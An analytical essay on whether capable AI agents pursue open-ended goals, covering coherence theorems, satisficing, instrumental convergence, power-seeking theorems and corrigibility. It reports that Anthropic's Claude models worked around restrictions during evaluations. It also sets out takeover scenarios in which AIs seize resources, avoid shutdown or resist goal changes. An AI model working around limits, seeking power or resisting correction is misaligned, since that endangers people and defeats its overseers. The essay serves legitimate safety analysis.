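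In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, often working around a restriction when they should have stopped. This is evidence that models can be persistent outside tests designed to provoke persistence, because a less persistent model would have stopped at the restriction. It also shows that a model can treat a limit set by people as an obstacle to get around, which is part of what Soares predicted.

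Getting round an obstacle to finish a task doesn't show that a model has final goals of its own. An agent that gets round a spending limit to order reagents may be pursuing only its current experiment, and may drop that when someone assigns it another. Evidence of a final goal would require a model to pursue the same outcome across unrelated tasks, including ones where its instructions gave it no reason to.

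## Whether planning towards a goal makes the goal open-ended

An agent that works around a spending limit to finish an experiment may be very persistent and still have nothing left to do once the experiment is over. A long-standing argument in AI safety holds that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises a quantity called expected utility. The mathematics gives some support to the idea that capable agents make consistent choices, but such choices can serve a bounded goal as well as an open-ended one. An expected utility maximiser therefore need not keep seeking more, though people often picture it that way.

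### The coherence argument

Suppose an agent that runs a laboratory can buy a reagent from three suppliers. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $10 to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with a contract with C, then pays $10 to switch to B, $10 to switch to A, and $10 to switch back to C. It now has the contract it started with and $30 less, and it is willing to make the same three trades again, losing another $30 each time. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

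Yudkowsky (2017) makes the same argument with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The agent choosing between suppliers has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, here keeping its first contract, would have been better for it in some respect and worse in none. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so an agent that always chose by fixed scores would never pay to go in a circle. The argument doesn't favour any particular supplier, because all six ways to rank three suppliers without ties protect the agent equally well.

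The argument extends to trade-offs. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant when the hospital could use ten more machines, moving the money would save 30 lives instead of one. An administrator who makes every such improvement will spend roughly as if each life had the same price, even without thinking of a figure.

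Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. If it uses these chances to price bets, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and it will lose $0.30 however the coin lands.

Yudkowsky concludes that an agent which avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it maximises expected utility. This means giving each outcome a number, its utility, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total. If a cure has a utility of 1 and failure 0, a research plan with a 30% chance of finding a cure has an expected utility of 0.3. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he suggests that a superintelligence would look consistent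 to people because they would be unable to spot its remaining mistakes.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit this description. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem states that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

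1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y when the other 90% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
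4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

The utilities only describe the preferences, so doubling them all, or adding a million to each, changes none of the agent's choices. The theorem identifies which preferences can be described numerically in this way, and it does not involve money pumps. A separate argument is needed to show that a capable agent would have such preferences.

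### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Utility can be defined over whole histories, with 1 point for each step at which the system does what it in fact does and 0 for anything else. A robot that only twitches scores 100 points in 100 steps, more than it would have scored for any other behaviour. The robot therefore maximises this function, although it has no goal in the ordinary sense and there is no obvious way to exploit it. Shah concludes that being able to describe a system as maximising expected utility is not enough to show that it is goal-directed.

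The same trick works for the agent with three suppliers. It wasted $30 if all that matters is which contract and how much money it ends up with, but if the whole history matters, it may like switching and have wasted nothing. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro of a person whose cyclic preferences between three cities lead to many wasted taxi rides, but the rides aren't wasted if the person enjoys them.

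One reply is to fix in advance which outcomes count. Economists do this when they test whether a shopper's choices are consistent. Suppose an agent has $4 to spend on two reagents, X and Y, and more of either is always useful. When X costs $1 a unit and Y costs $2, it buys two units of Y. When the prices are swapped, it buys two units of X. Each time, it could have bought the other pair for $2 and had money left over, so its choices imply that it prefers each pair to the other. No utility function over amounts of reagent fits this behaviour. Afriat's theorem gives the general test for choices of this kind.

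*Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics paper, proposes using such tests to train AI models. If training could reduce violations to zero, a model's choices would be consistent without anyone specifying its utility function. An earlier version of *Revealed Rationality* says that the resulting beliefs and utilities "could be terrible", so developers would still need other training signals. This kind of consistency excludes some behaviour, but only because somebody decided, independently of the theorems, that reagents matter and switching doesn't.

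Another reply is based on what can physically be built. With ten possible observations at each step, a system that chose a random action for every possible history would need a table with 10^20 entries to cover just 20 steps. Real systems have to produce their behaviour from something much more compact, and pursuing a simple goal is a compact way to produce competent behaviour. Twitching is compact too, but nobody would build a superintelligence that only twitched. Shah agrees that nobody would, and says that this is a fact about what people choose to build, which the theorems don't establish. He also expects a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

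*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021) develops a similar reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that a system which already cares about some outcomes loses by being inconsistent, so it has a reason to correct itself. If the laboratory agent notices that it has paid $30 for nothing, it can settle on a ranking of suppliers and spend its money on experiments instead. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly holds that consistency is compatible with any behaviour but probably increases together with goal-directedness.

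This is the best of the replies because it explains why a partly goal-directed system might become more so. But the system must already have some goals, and a twitching robot has none that would give it a reason to change. The reply also concerns how consistently a system pursues its goals, not how much work those goals require. The agent that settles on a supplier wastes less money, but its task is no larger than before.

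### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in 2023, pointing out that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and the theorem about betting on coins constrains only beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

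Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between two identical pots of $10, it will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But suppose the laboratory agent must choose between $10 million for research on the childhood form of a disease (A) and $10 million for research on the adult form (B). It might have no preference between them, and still have none between B and only $9 million for the childhood form (A−). Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

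Such an agent can lose money. It holds A and agrees to swap it for B, since it doesn't prefer A. It then agrees to swap B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B. It ends up with the same research programme and $1 million less. But its preferences didn't force it to make either swap, and it can avoid the loss by following the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A− and keeps B. Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. The rule also never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason ahead about them.

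Another philosopher, Johan Gustafsson, published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022. His arguments for the other three assume completeness, so they depend on his case for it. Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still obtain, so it wouldn't matter that the agent once had A. Thornley answers that even if this is right about rationality, it doesn't predict how an AI system will behave. A system can easily remember what it turned down, and has good reason to.

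Shah replied that Thornley was using "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and gave a short proof that an agent which puts a price on every swap must have transitive preferences if nobody can drain its money through a series of swaps. Thornley accepted the proof but said it only rules out cyclic preferences. An agent that puts a price on every swap has no gaps in its preferences, so the proof doesn't answer his objection.

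Gaps in an agent's preferences may matter less in practice than in theory. An agent that takes B and then refuses A− acts exactly as an agent with a firm preference for B would. Over a single series of choices, people might be unable to tell a careful agent with such gaps from a maximiser. Thornley's objection to the proof is still correct. Capable agents have a reason to avoid wasting what they value, but they can do so without becoming expected-utility maximisers.

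### What further resources are worth

Even if all these objections fail and a superintelligence maximises expected utility perfectly, its goal can still be bounded, because the four conditions don't require it to distinguish any minimum number of outcomes. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares gives the enchanted broomstick from the Arbital example a utility function that equals 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This function is fully consistent, and no amount of water can score more than 1.

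If the institute's agent values a cure at 1 and anything else at 0, its expected utility is the probability that it has found a cure. Once that probability reaches 99.9%, further resources, even control of the whole planet, can raise its expected utility by at most 0.001.

Whether the agent keeps checking depends on whether continuing has any downside by its own standards. Suppose that each further check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first adds 0.0009 to its expected utility, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. If every check also subtracts 0.00005, the agent runs two more and stops. If each check subtracts more than 0.001, it stops immediately. If checks subtract nothing, a strict maximiser continues for as long as it can find any way to raise the probability, because even a gain of one part in a billion increases its expected utility.

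Using more resources has to count against something the agent cares about. An agent that cares only about the cure will ignore its electricity bill, unless the money would help with the cure. A designer could lower the agent's score for each unit of energy it uses, or the agent could have other work that needs the same equipment. Even without these deterrents, an action may put the cure at risk. If the agent tries to seize a power station to run more checks, the station's operators might respond by destroying the agent's work. If the agent already has a 99.9% chance of success, it gains from the attempt only if the chance of ruining everything is below 0.1%.

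By contrast, a second agent's utility might be a count, such as the number of healthy years that patients live. If that number rises in proportion to the agent's resources, doubling its resources doubles its utility. The table compares the two agents, assuming that each doubling of resources halves the first agent's remaining chance of failure.

| Resources | Expected utility of finding one cure | Expected number of healthy years |
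|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.999 | 1 million |
| 2× | 0.9995 | 2 million |
| 4× | 0.99975 | 4 million |
| 8× | 0.999875 | 8 million |

The second agent also has reason to take far greater risks. It should accept a gamble that either doubles its resources or destroys everything whenever the chance of destruction is below 50%. The first agent gains only 0.0005 from the first doubling, so it should accept the gamble only if that chance is below about 0.05%. This difference comes only from what the agents value. Both satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and they may be equally good at planning.

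A goal can also be bounded in amount but not in time. An agent that has to keep the disease from ever returning can't score more than complete success, but it has to guard against new outbreaks indefinitely, and there may always be another precaution to take. *Superintelligence 12*, Grace's 2014 reading guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions short time horizons, risk aversion and goals that take few resources to achieve as features that should make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive to an AI system. Designers could in principle choose all of these, but the coherence argument gives no reason to expect training to produce them.

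### The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known example of a limited task with unlimited consequences. He suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In the AI Alignment Forum's version, *riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

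Although a proof is a bounded goal, searching for one can give a program a strong reason to acquire hardware. The calculation for the cure assumed that success was already almost certain. Suppose instead that the program has a 10% chance of finding a proof with the computers it has, and would have a 60% chance with all the computers it could build from the Earth. The extra hardware is then worth 0.5 to it, half of the most it could gain. It would be willing to attempt a takeover as long as the chance of ruining the project was below five in six. An unsolved problem can give an agent as strong a reason to acquire resources as an open-ended goal does, though the reason mostly disappears once the problem is solved.

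An AI may still have a small reason to keep acting after it seems to have reached its goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the example of an AI that has to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always does better by becoming more certain that there are really ten than by doing nothing. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked leaves very little doubt, but a strict maximiser with no penalty for using resources could still use a planet's worth of them to look for errors in the checker.

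The story depends on several assumptions besides intelligence. The program must care about the proof and give hardly any weight to the people and things it destroys. It must also be able to act outside the computer and, unlike a pure theorem prover, have a model of the world in which power stations and cities are potential resources. Its chance of taking over must be high enough to justify the risk of failure.

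The extra hardware must also help enough, and it might not, because even a huge increase in computing power lets a blind search look only slightly further ahead. A better idea for the proof might achieve more than a planet full of computers, and a superintelligence should be good at finding ideas. Hardware would help more if the program could use it to try many different ideas at once.

The assumption about values is the most important of these. The Alignment Forum entry classes the story as a "subgoal stomp", an error in which a sub-goal overrides the larger goal it was meant to serve. People want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they want to understand mathematics. If the program pursued the proof only as an instrumental goal, for the sake of those people, killing them would defeat its purpose. The program becomes dangerous if the proof is its final goal. The psychologist Steven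 Pinker, whom Grace quotes in the reading guide, dismisses AI disaster stories for projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence and points out that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate. But Minsky's program has no such wish, and takes over the Earth only because somebody gave it a narrow goal and left out everything else.

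One reader of the guide suggested simply telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. A system that can understand "make ten paperclips" would probably understand the rest too, but it could understand the instruction without having it as a goal. In Bostrom's account, a system that people ask to make them smile may know what they meant and still paralyse their faces into a grin, because its goal is the smile. The reader's instruction would work if training made the system care about all of it. Whether training can do that is a separate question from whether planning makes goals open-ended.

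### Satisficing

Another way to avoid endless checking is to build a system that doesn't maximise. Herbert Simon, who helped to build the General Problem Solver, observed that people usually stop looking when they find an option that is good enough, rather than searching for the best one. He called this satisficing. A satisficing agent with a threshold of 95% would accept the first plan that it thinks has at least a 95% chance of producing a cure. Once it has a cure that it is 99.9% sure about, it has no reason to run another check, even if the check would use no resources.

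A satisficer is different from a maximiser with a bounded utility function, although people often confuse them. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan that yields at least nine paperclips on average, while a maximiser has a utility that rises with each paperclip up to nine and then stays flat. A gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, and otherwise none, yields ten on average, so the satisficer accepts it. The maximiser values the prize the same as nine paperclips, so it considers the gamble almost worthless. A threshold on the average can therefore lead to absurd choices, whereas a threshold on the probability of success, like the 95% in the medical example, rules out this gamble.

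Some AI safety researchers argue that a satisficer may become a maximiser anyway. If U is what the agent values, then in general

expected U if a maximiser acts ≥ expected U if a satisficer acts

because the maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer could meet its threshold by its own efforts, it could also meet it by rewriting itself as a maximiser. For software that can modify its own code, that might be easier than working out a complicated plan for curing a disease. A satisficer that can't change its own code could build a separate maximiser instead.

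In some cases a satisficer can reach its threshold only by changing how it chooses. Suppose an agent wants at least nine paperclips on average and plays a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and if it refuses them it gets ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If it first turns itself into a maximiser, it will refuse the nine and can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets its target. But it could get the same result by committing to refuse that one offer, which is a much smaller change than becoming a maximiser for good.

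The inequality also has exceptions. Other agents might punish maximisers, and an agent with several thresholds to meet could fail some of them if it built a machine that maximised just one. More importantly, the argument shows only that building a maximiser would be good enough for a satisficer, not that a satisficer would prefer it. If an ordinary research plan also meets the threshold, the agent's choice depends on which plan it happens to consider first. Relying on this in a superintelligence is uncomfortable, but designers could make use of it by having the system consider familiar plans that need few resources before drastic ones. This would work well for easy tasks. For a disease that nobody knows how to treat, all the familiar plans might fall short of 95%, and the system would go on to consider the drastic ones.

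## Resources and power as sub-goals of most goals

Minsky's program takes over the Earth only because more computers would help it find a proof. A program whose goal was to solve a different hard problem, get rich or map the stars could use the same computers. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence. If it is right, people can predict part of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal.

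### The thesis and its conditions

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) stresses that nobody has to program these drives in. They follow from the assumption that the system acts rationally on some goal, because being destroyed would stop it from making progress towards almost any goal. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a system that has no goal.

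Bostrom's version of the thesis is that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking (which includes useful knowledge), better technology, and resources. He dislikes the word "drive" for these because it suggests an inner urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but they do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of most other things they want.

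Each of these sub-goals depends on circumstances. Suppose the institute's agent expects to need five years to find a cure. If somebody switches it off after two, it can't do the rest of the work, so it has a reason to stay on. But if an equally good copy would take over, switching the agent off wouldn't set back its goal. Bostrom therefore expects software that can copy itself to care less about the survival of any one copy. New technology is worth having only if it saves more resources than it takes to develop and learn, and resources are worth collecting only if the agent can use them and rivals don't already hold them.

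In Bostrom's most dramatic scenario, a superintelligence with no serious rivals might build a self-copying spacecraft and, with one launch, gradually collect the matter of many solar systems. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use that matter to build defences and computers for planning. The scenario assumes all the conditions that favour acquiring resources, including advanced technology and a lack of rivals, so it is poor evidence about an agent with ordinary technology and many competitors.

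### Taking resources from a region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the argument about resources mathematically. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent assigns resources to regions and takes actions there that can use up resources or produce more. The agent values each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total value.

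Their theorems are about "cheap lunches", plans for one region that return all the resources they use and produce some extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch is available there that doesn't tie up resources it needs elsewhere. The first theorem states that at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region. The second states that all of its best plans do so if the extra resources would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. The third extends this to a region the agent does care about, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in that region.

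Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or spent. The agent can burn a bit, which leaves it permanently spent and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region of four bits that the agent doesn't care about, and the only other region, which it does care about, contains four 0s. If the agent leaves the people alone, it can score at most 2, by burning two of the 0s and using the energy to change the other two. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can change all four 0s and score 4.

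Suppose the agent also places some value on leaving the people's region exactly as it is. If that value is below 2, the agent still burns the region, and if it is above 2, the agent leaves the region alone. Caring about people a little therefore doesn't protect them when their resources are useful enough.

Some writers expected cooperation to protect people. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to become ethical because they benefit from cooperation and trade. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, however, the agent trades only when it gains more that way than by taking, so trade would offer people little protection from an agent far more powerful than everyone else. Others suggested that a superintelligence would not need our resources because space contains so many. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take both. The Earth's resources are safe only if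 the agent would lose more than it gained by taking them.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that how much a superintelligence would care about people is an input to the model, not a result. Designers would presumably set that number high, and resources in the toy universe would then flow into the people's region. This is a good objection to treating the theorems as a forecast. But a high number helps only if the agent cares about the right thing. An agent that cares greatly about how many 1s are in the people's region will turn nearly every bit there into a 1, even if the people wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s.

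### Counting end states

An example shows why keeping options open suits most goals. An agent must choose between two paths and can't turn back. The left path leads to one end state, and the right path leads to a choice of three. Suppose the values the agent places on the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies on the right three times in four. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the state on the left is worth an average of 0.5, and the best of the three on the right is worth an average of 0.75. With 99 end states on the right, the best one would lie there 99% of the time.

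The values don't have to be independent. Any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest value on the right.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) generalise this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define a state's power as the best reward the agent could obtain from that state on, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. In the example, power is 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right. They prove that if one set of options contains a copy of another, then for any assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

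"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" represents being shut down as a state that the agent can never leave. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, most reward functions make it better to end up in a different state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost that catches the player ends the game, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. If someone replaced the game's scoring with arbitrary rewards, most of the replacements would still favour staying alive.

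The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about its next state has no reason to prefer the right-hand path, because the first state on each path is equally likely to be the better one. The proofs also assume that the agent chooses perfectly and knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to apply to trained systems, but they haven't proved this.

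An action that leads to more power can still be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. A traveller might face a similar choice between a direct road to two of three towns and a slightly longer road to a junction from which all three can be reached. The junction offers more options, but the direct road is better for the two in three travellers who want to go to a town it reaches.

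Thorstad (2026) raises a more serious objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines the designers replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example of the fork, if there were seven ways of counting sheep on the left, the best end state would be there seven times in ten.

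Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If they wouldn't, because all the ways of counting sheep are equally worthless to them, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The second answer is more plausible. Counting states is informative only when they differ in ways that agents are likely to care about. Money and computing power probably do make such a difference, since they affect which diseases get cured and which buildings get built, but we know that from experience with real goals, not from the theorem.

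### From useful to pursued

Thorstad also argues that Bostrom's statement of the thesis conflates two claims. The first, goal realisation, is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, goal pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival, which may help with one of an agent's goals without serving all of its goals taken together.

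The argument for catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly any try to rule the world.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that an agent's scruples are part of what it weighs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem already allows for this, since their agent takes a region's resources only when it gains more than it loses by its own standards. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is consistent with the theorem. The disagreement is therefore over how much a superintelligence would gain from taking resources and how strong its scruples would be.

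A superintelligence could gain much more from acquiring resources than people are ever offered. Suppose an agent counts harming people as a loss of 1,000 and each unit of resources as a gain of 1. It will refuse to harm anyone for 500 units but agree for 2,000. If its goal is open-ended, a big enough opportunity will always outweigh a scruple of fixed size. This can't happen if achieving the goal is worth less than 1,000 in total, or if the agent treats the scruple as a rule that no gain can override. A superintelligence could therefore be more dangerous than a human with the same scruples, but only if it weighs them against gains in this way.

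Thorstad doubts that training would produce such an agent, because training, like upbringing, doesn't assign values at random. Rearranging a person's values might produce someone who dislikes helping an old lady across the street and enjoys robbing her, but it isn't luck that most people aren't like this. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but they add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

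Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand more than the literal words of an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if a restriction blocked its progress in the middle of a long task. Anthropic's models have sometimes worked around restrictions in that situation.

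Thorstad also draws on the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who studied agents with randomly selected desires in a paper first circulated as *Instrumental Convergence?*. As Thorstad reports, Gallow found that such agents tend to favour only keeping their options open, keeping their present desires, and leaving less to chance. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. One reader of Gallow's draft objected that its models include no actions resembling gathering resources, so they could hardly have shown that agents would gather them. If that is right, Gallow's result leaves open whether such agents would seek resources.

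### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the thesis without assuming that agents collect rewards or that the world has regions. He describes each option by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about after choosing it. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its goals are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite and any pattern of values is possible except indifference between all the outcomes.

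He then compares four ways in which one option could give an agent more power than another:

| The more powerful option's lotteries | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Include all of the other option's lotteries, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| Extend beyond the other option's lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| Include all of the other's and more, once the outcomes are relabelled | Is at least as likely to choose it |
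| Extend beyond the other's in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | Is more likely to choose it |

Survival usually counts as more power in the first sense, because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery and a surviving one could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Extra money might count in the second sense if it improved the agent's chances no matter what it wanted. Relabelling allows comparisons between options that lead to different outcomes, such as the two paths at the fork.

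Many choices can't be ranked in any of these ways, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power would predict what agents with random goals tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that hates only one outcome should take the first option, because the second leaves an 8% chance of that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

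The thesis is most predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent Tarsney considers finds such power attractive, but not enough to take any risk to get it. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.95 to an agent, on a scale where its favourite outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt to gain power is worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.3 without trying, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 32%. If it can already expect 0.9, the chance has to be above about 95%.

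If a superintelligence had a real chance of controlling the world, we could predict its desire for power more easily than most of its choices. The thesis would be much less useful for predicting the behavior of a system surrounded by others of similar strength, for which seeking power was risky and could bring only modest gains.

Gallow complains that some definitions of power make it trivial that an agent wants power, because they define power as the ability to get what one wants. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would make sacrifices and take risks to gain power, which is what matters in practice. But he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and an agent could be averse to seeking power. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. If everyone in a group of friends would accept anyone else's choice of pizza toppings, each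 of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Whether agents have a reason to keep their goals

An agent that changes its final goal will probably stop working towards the old one, so Bostrom expects most agents to resist such changes. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Rhys Southan explains in *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal* that keeping a goal usually does help to achieve it, but that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has any reason to pursue it.

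In an example from the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never instrumentally irrational.

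The critic who gave this example replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knowingly makes sure that it won't be. This reply is convincing if her goal is about the wall, because the wall will be unfinished whatever she wants tomorrow. It is less convincing if she wants to paint only for as long as she feels like painting, just as a thirsty person has no reason to stay thirsty in order to keep drinking.

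The difference is in how an agent evaluates the future. Suppose the institute's agent would cure 100 patients this year and, if it keeps its goal, another 100 next year. If it judges both years by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 200 and abandoning it scores 100. If it judges each year by whatever goal it will have then, next year's cures may add nothing to the score. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier concluded that agents that judge the future by their present goals resist changes to those goals.

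Agents of the second kind wouldn't mind people correcting them, which might make them seem safer. But one participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent that judges each year by the goal it will have then can score perfectly by giving itself a very easy goal. Such an agent would be of little use for curing a disease. The same participant knew of no satisfactory formal description of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

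Southan answered that the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, only that they could do so without being instrumentally irrational. He found it plausible that developers would build systems that protect their goals for other reasons. This conclusion is much weaker than the abstract argument might suggest. A system that plans years ahead for a result in the world, as a medical research agent must, will probably judge its future by its present goal, and Bostrom's argument then applies.

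Bostrom himself lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, or drop part of a complicated goal because storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. An agent could also have a final goal about its own values, such as becoming more compassionate.

### Sub-goals that come with constraints

These arguments all concern sub-goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of its final goal. In 2025 the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell pointed out that an agent treats a sub-goal differently from a final goal, in ways that might make AI systems safer.

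They imagine a person whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. The person has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a sub-goal. But if they smash the eggs or melt the oven while rushing out to buy cocoa, they can no longer bake the cake. The sub-goal is therefore worth achieving only in ways that leave the other steps possible, and nobody has to state this constraint.

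In their second example, a chef's final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant, and baking a cake for a customer is only a sub-goal. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so it makes sense to avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that might be needed. Other chefs share the kitchen and will lose time if they can't find the eggs, so the chef should put things back where the others expect them or tell them where things are.

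Instrumental convergence can lead an agent to hoard resources or to share them, depending on its goal. Nearly every job in a restaurant takes clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake might grab as much of these as possible, while a chef who wants the restaurant to succeed has a reason to leave them free for the others, and even to clean a counter for someone else.

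Wentworth and Lorell hope to use this to build corrigible systems, which let people correct them or shut them down. Their boldest suggestion is to leave out final goals. A system's highest-level goals would be the same kind of goal as its sub-goals, so it would pursue them while trying not to get in the way of others and keeping its activities predictable and visible. They think this might be a natural design, since a general problem-solver has to handle sub-goals anyway.

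One objection is that the constraints protect only those who work toward the same goal. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Similarly, an agent collecting tissue samples for the institute has a reason not to break the institute's freezers, but the search for a cure gives it no reason to spare a neighbouring factory's power supply.

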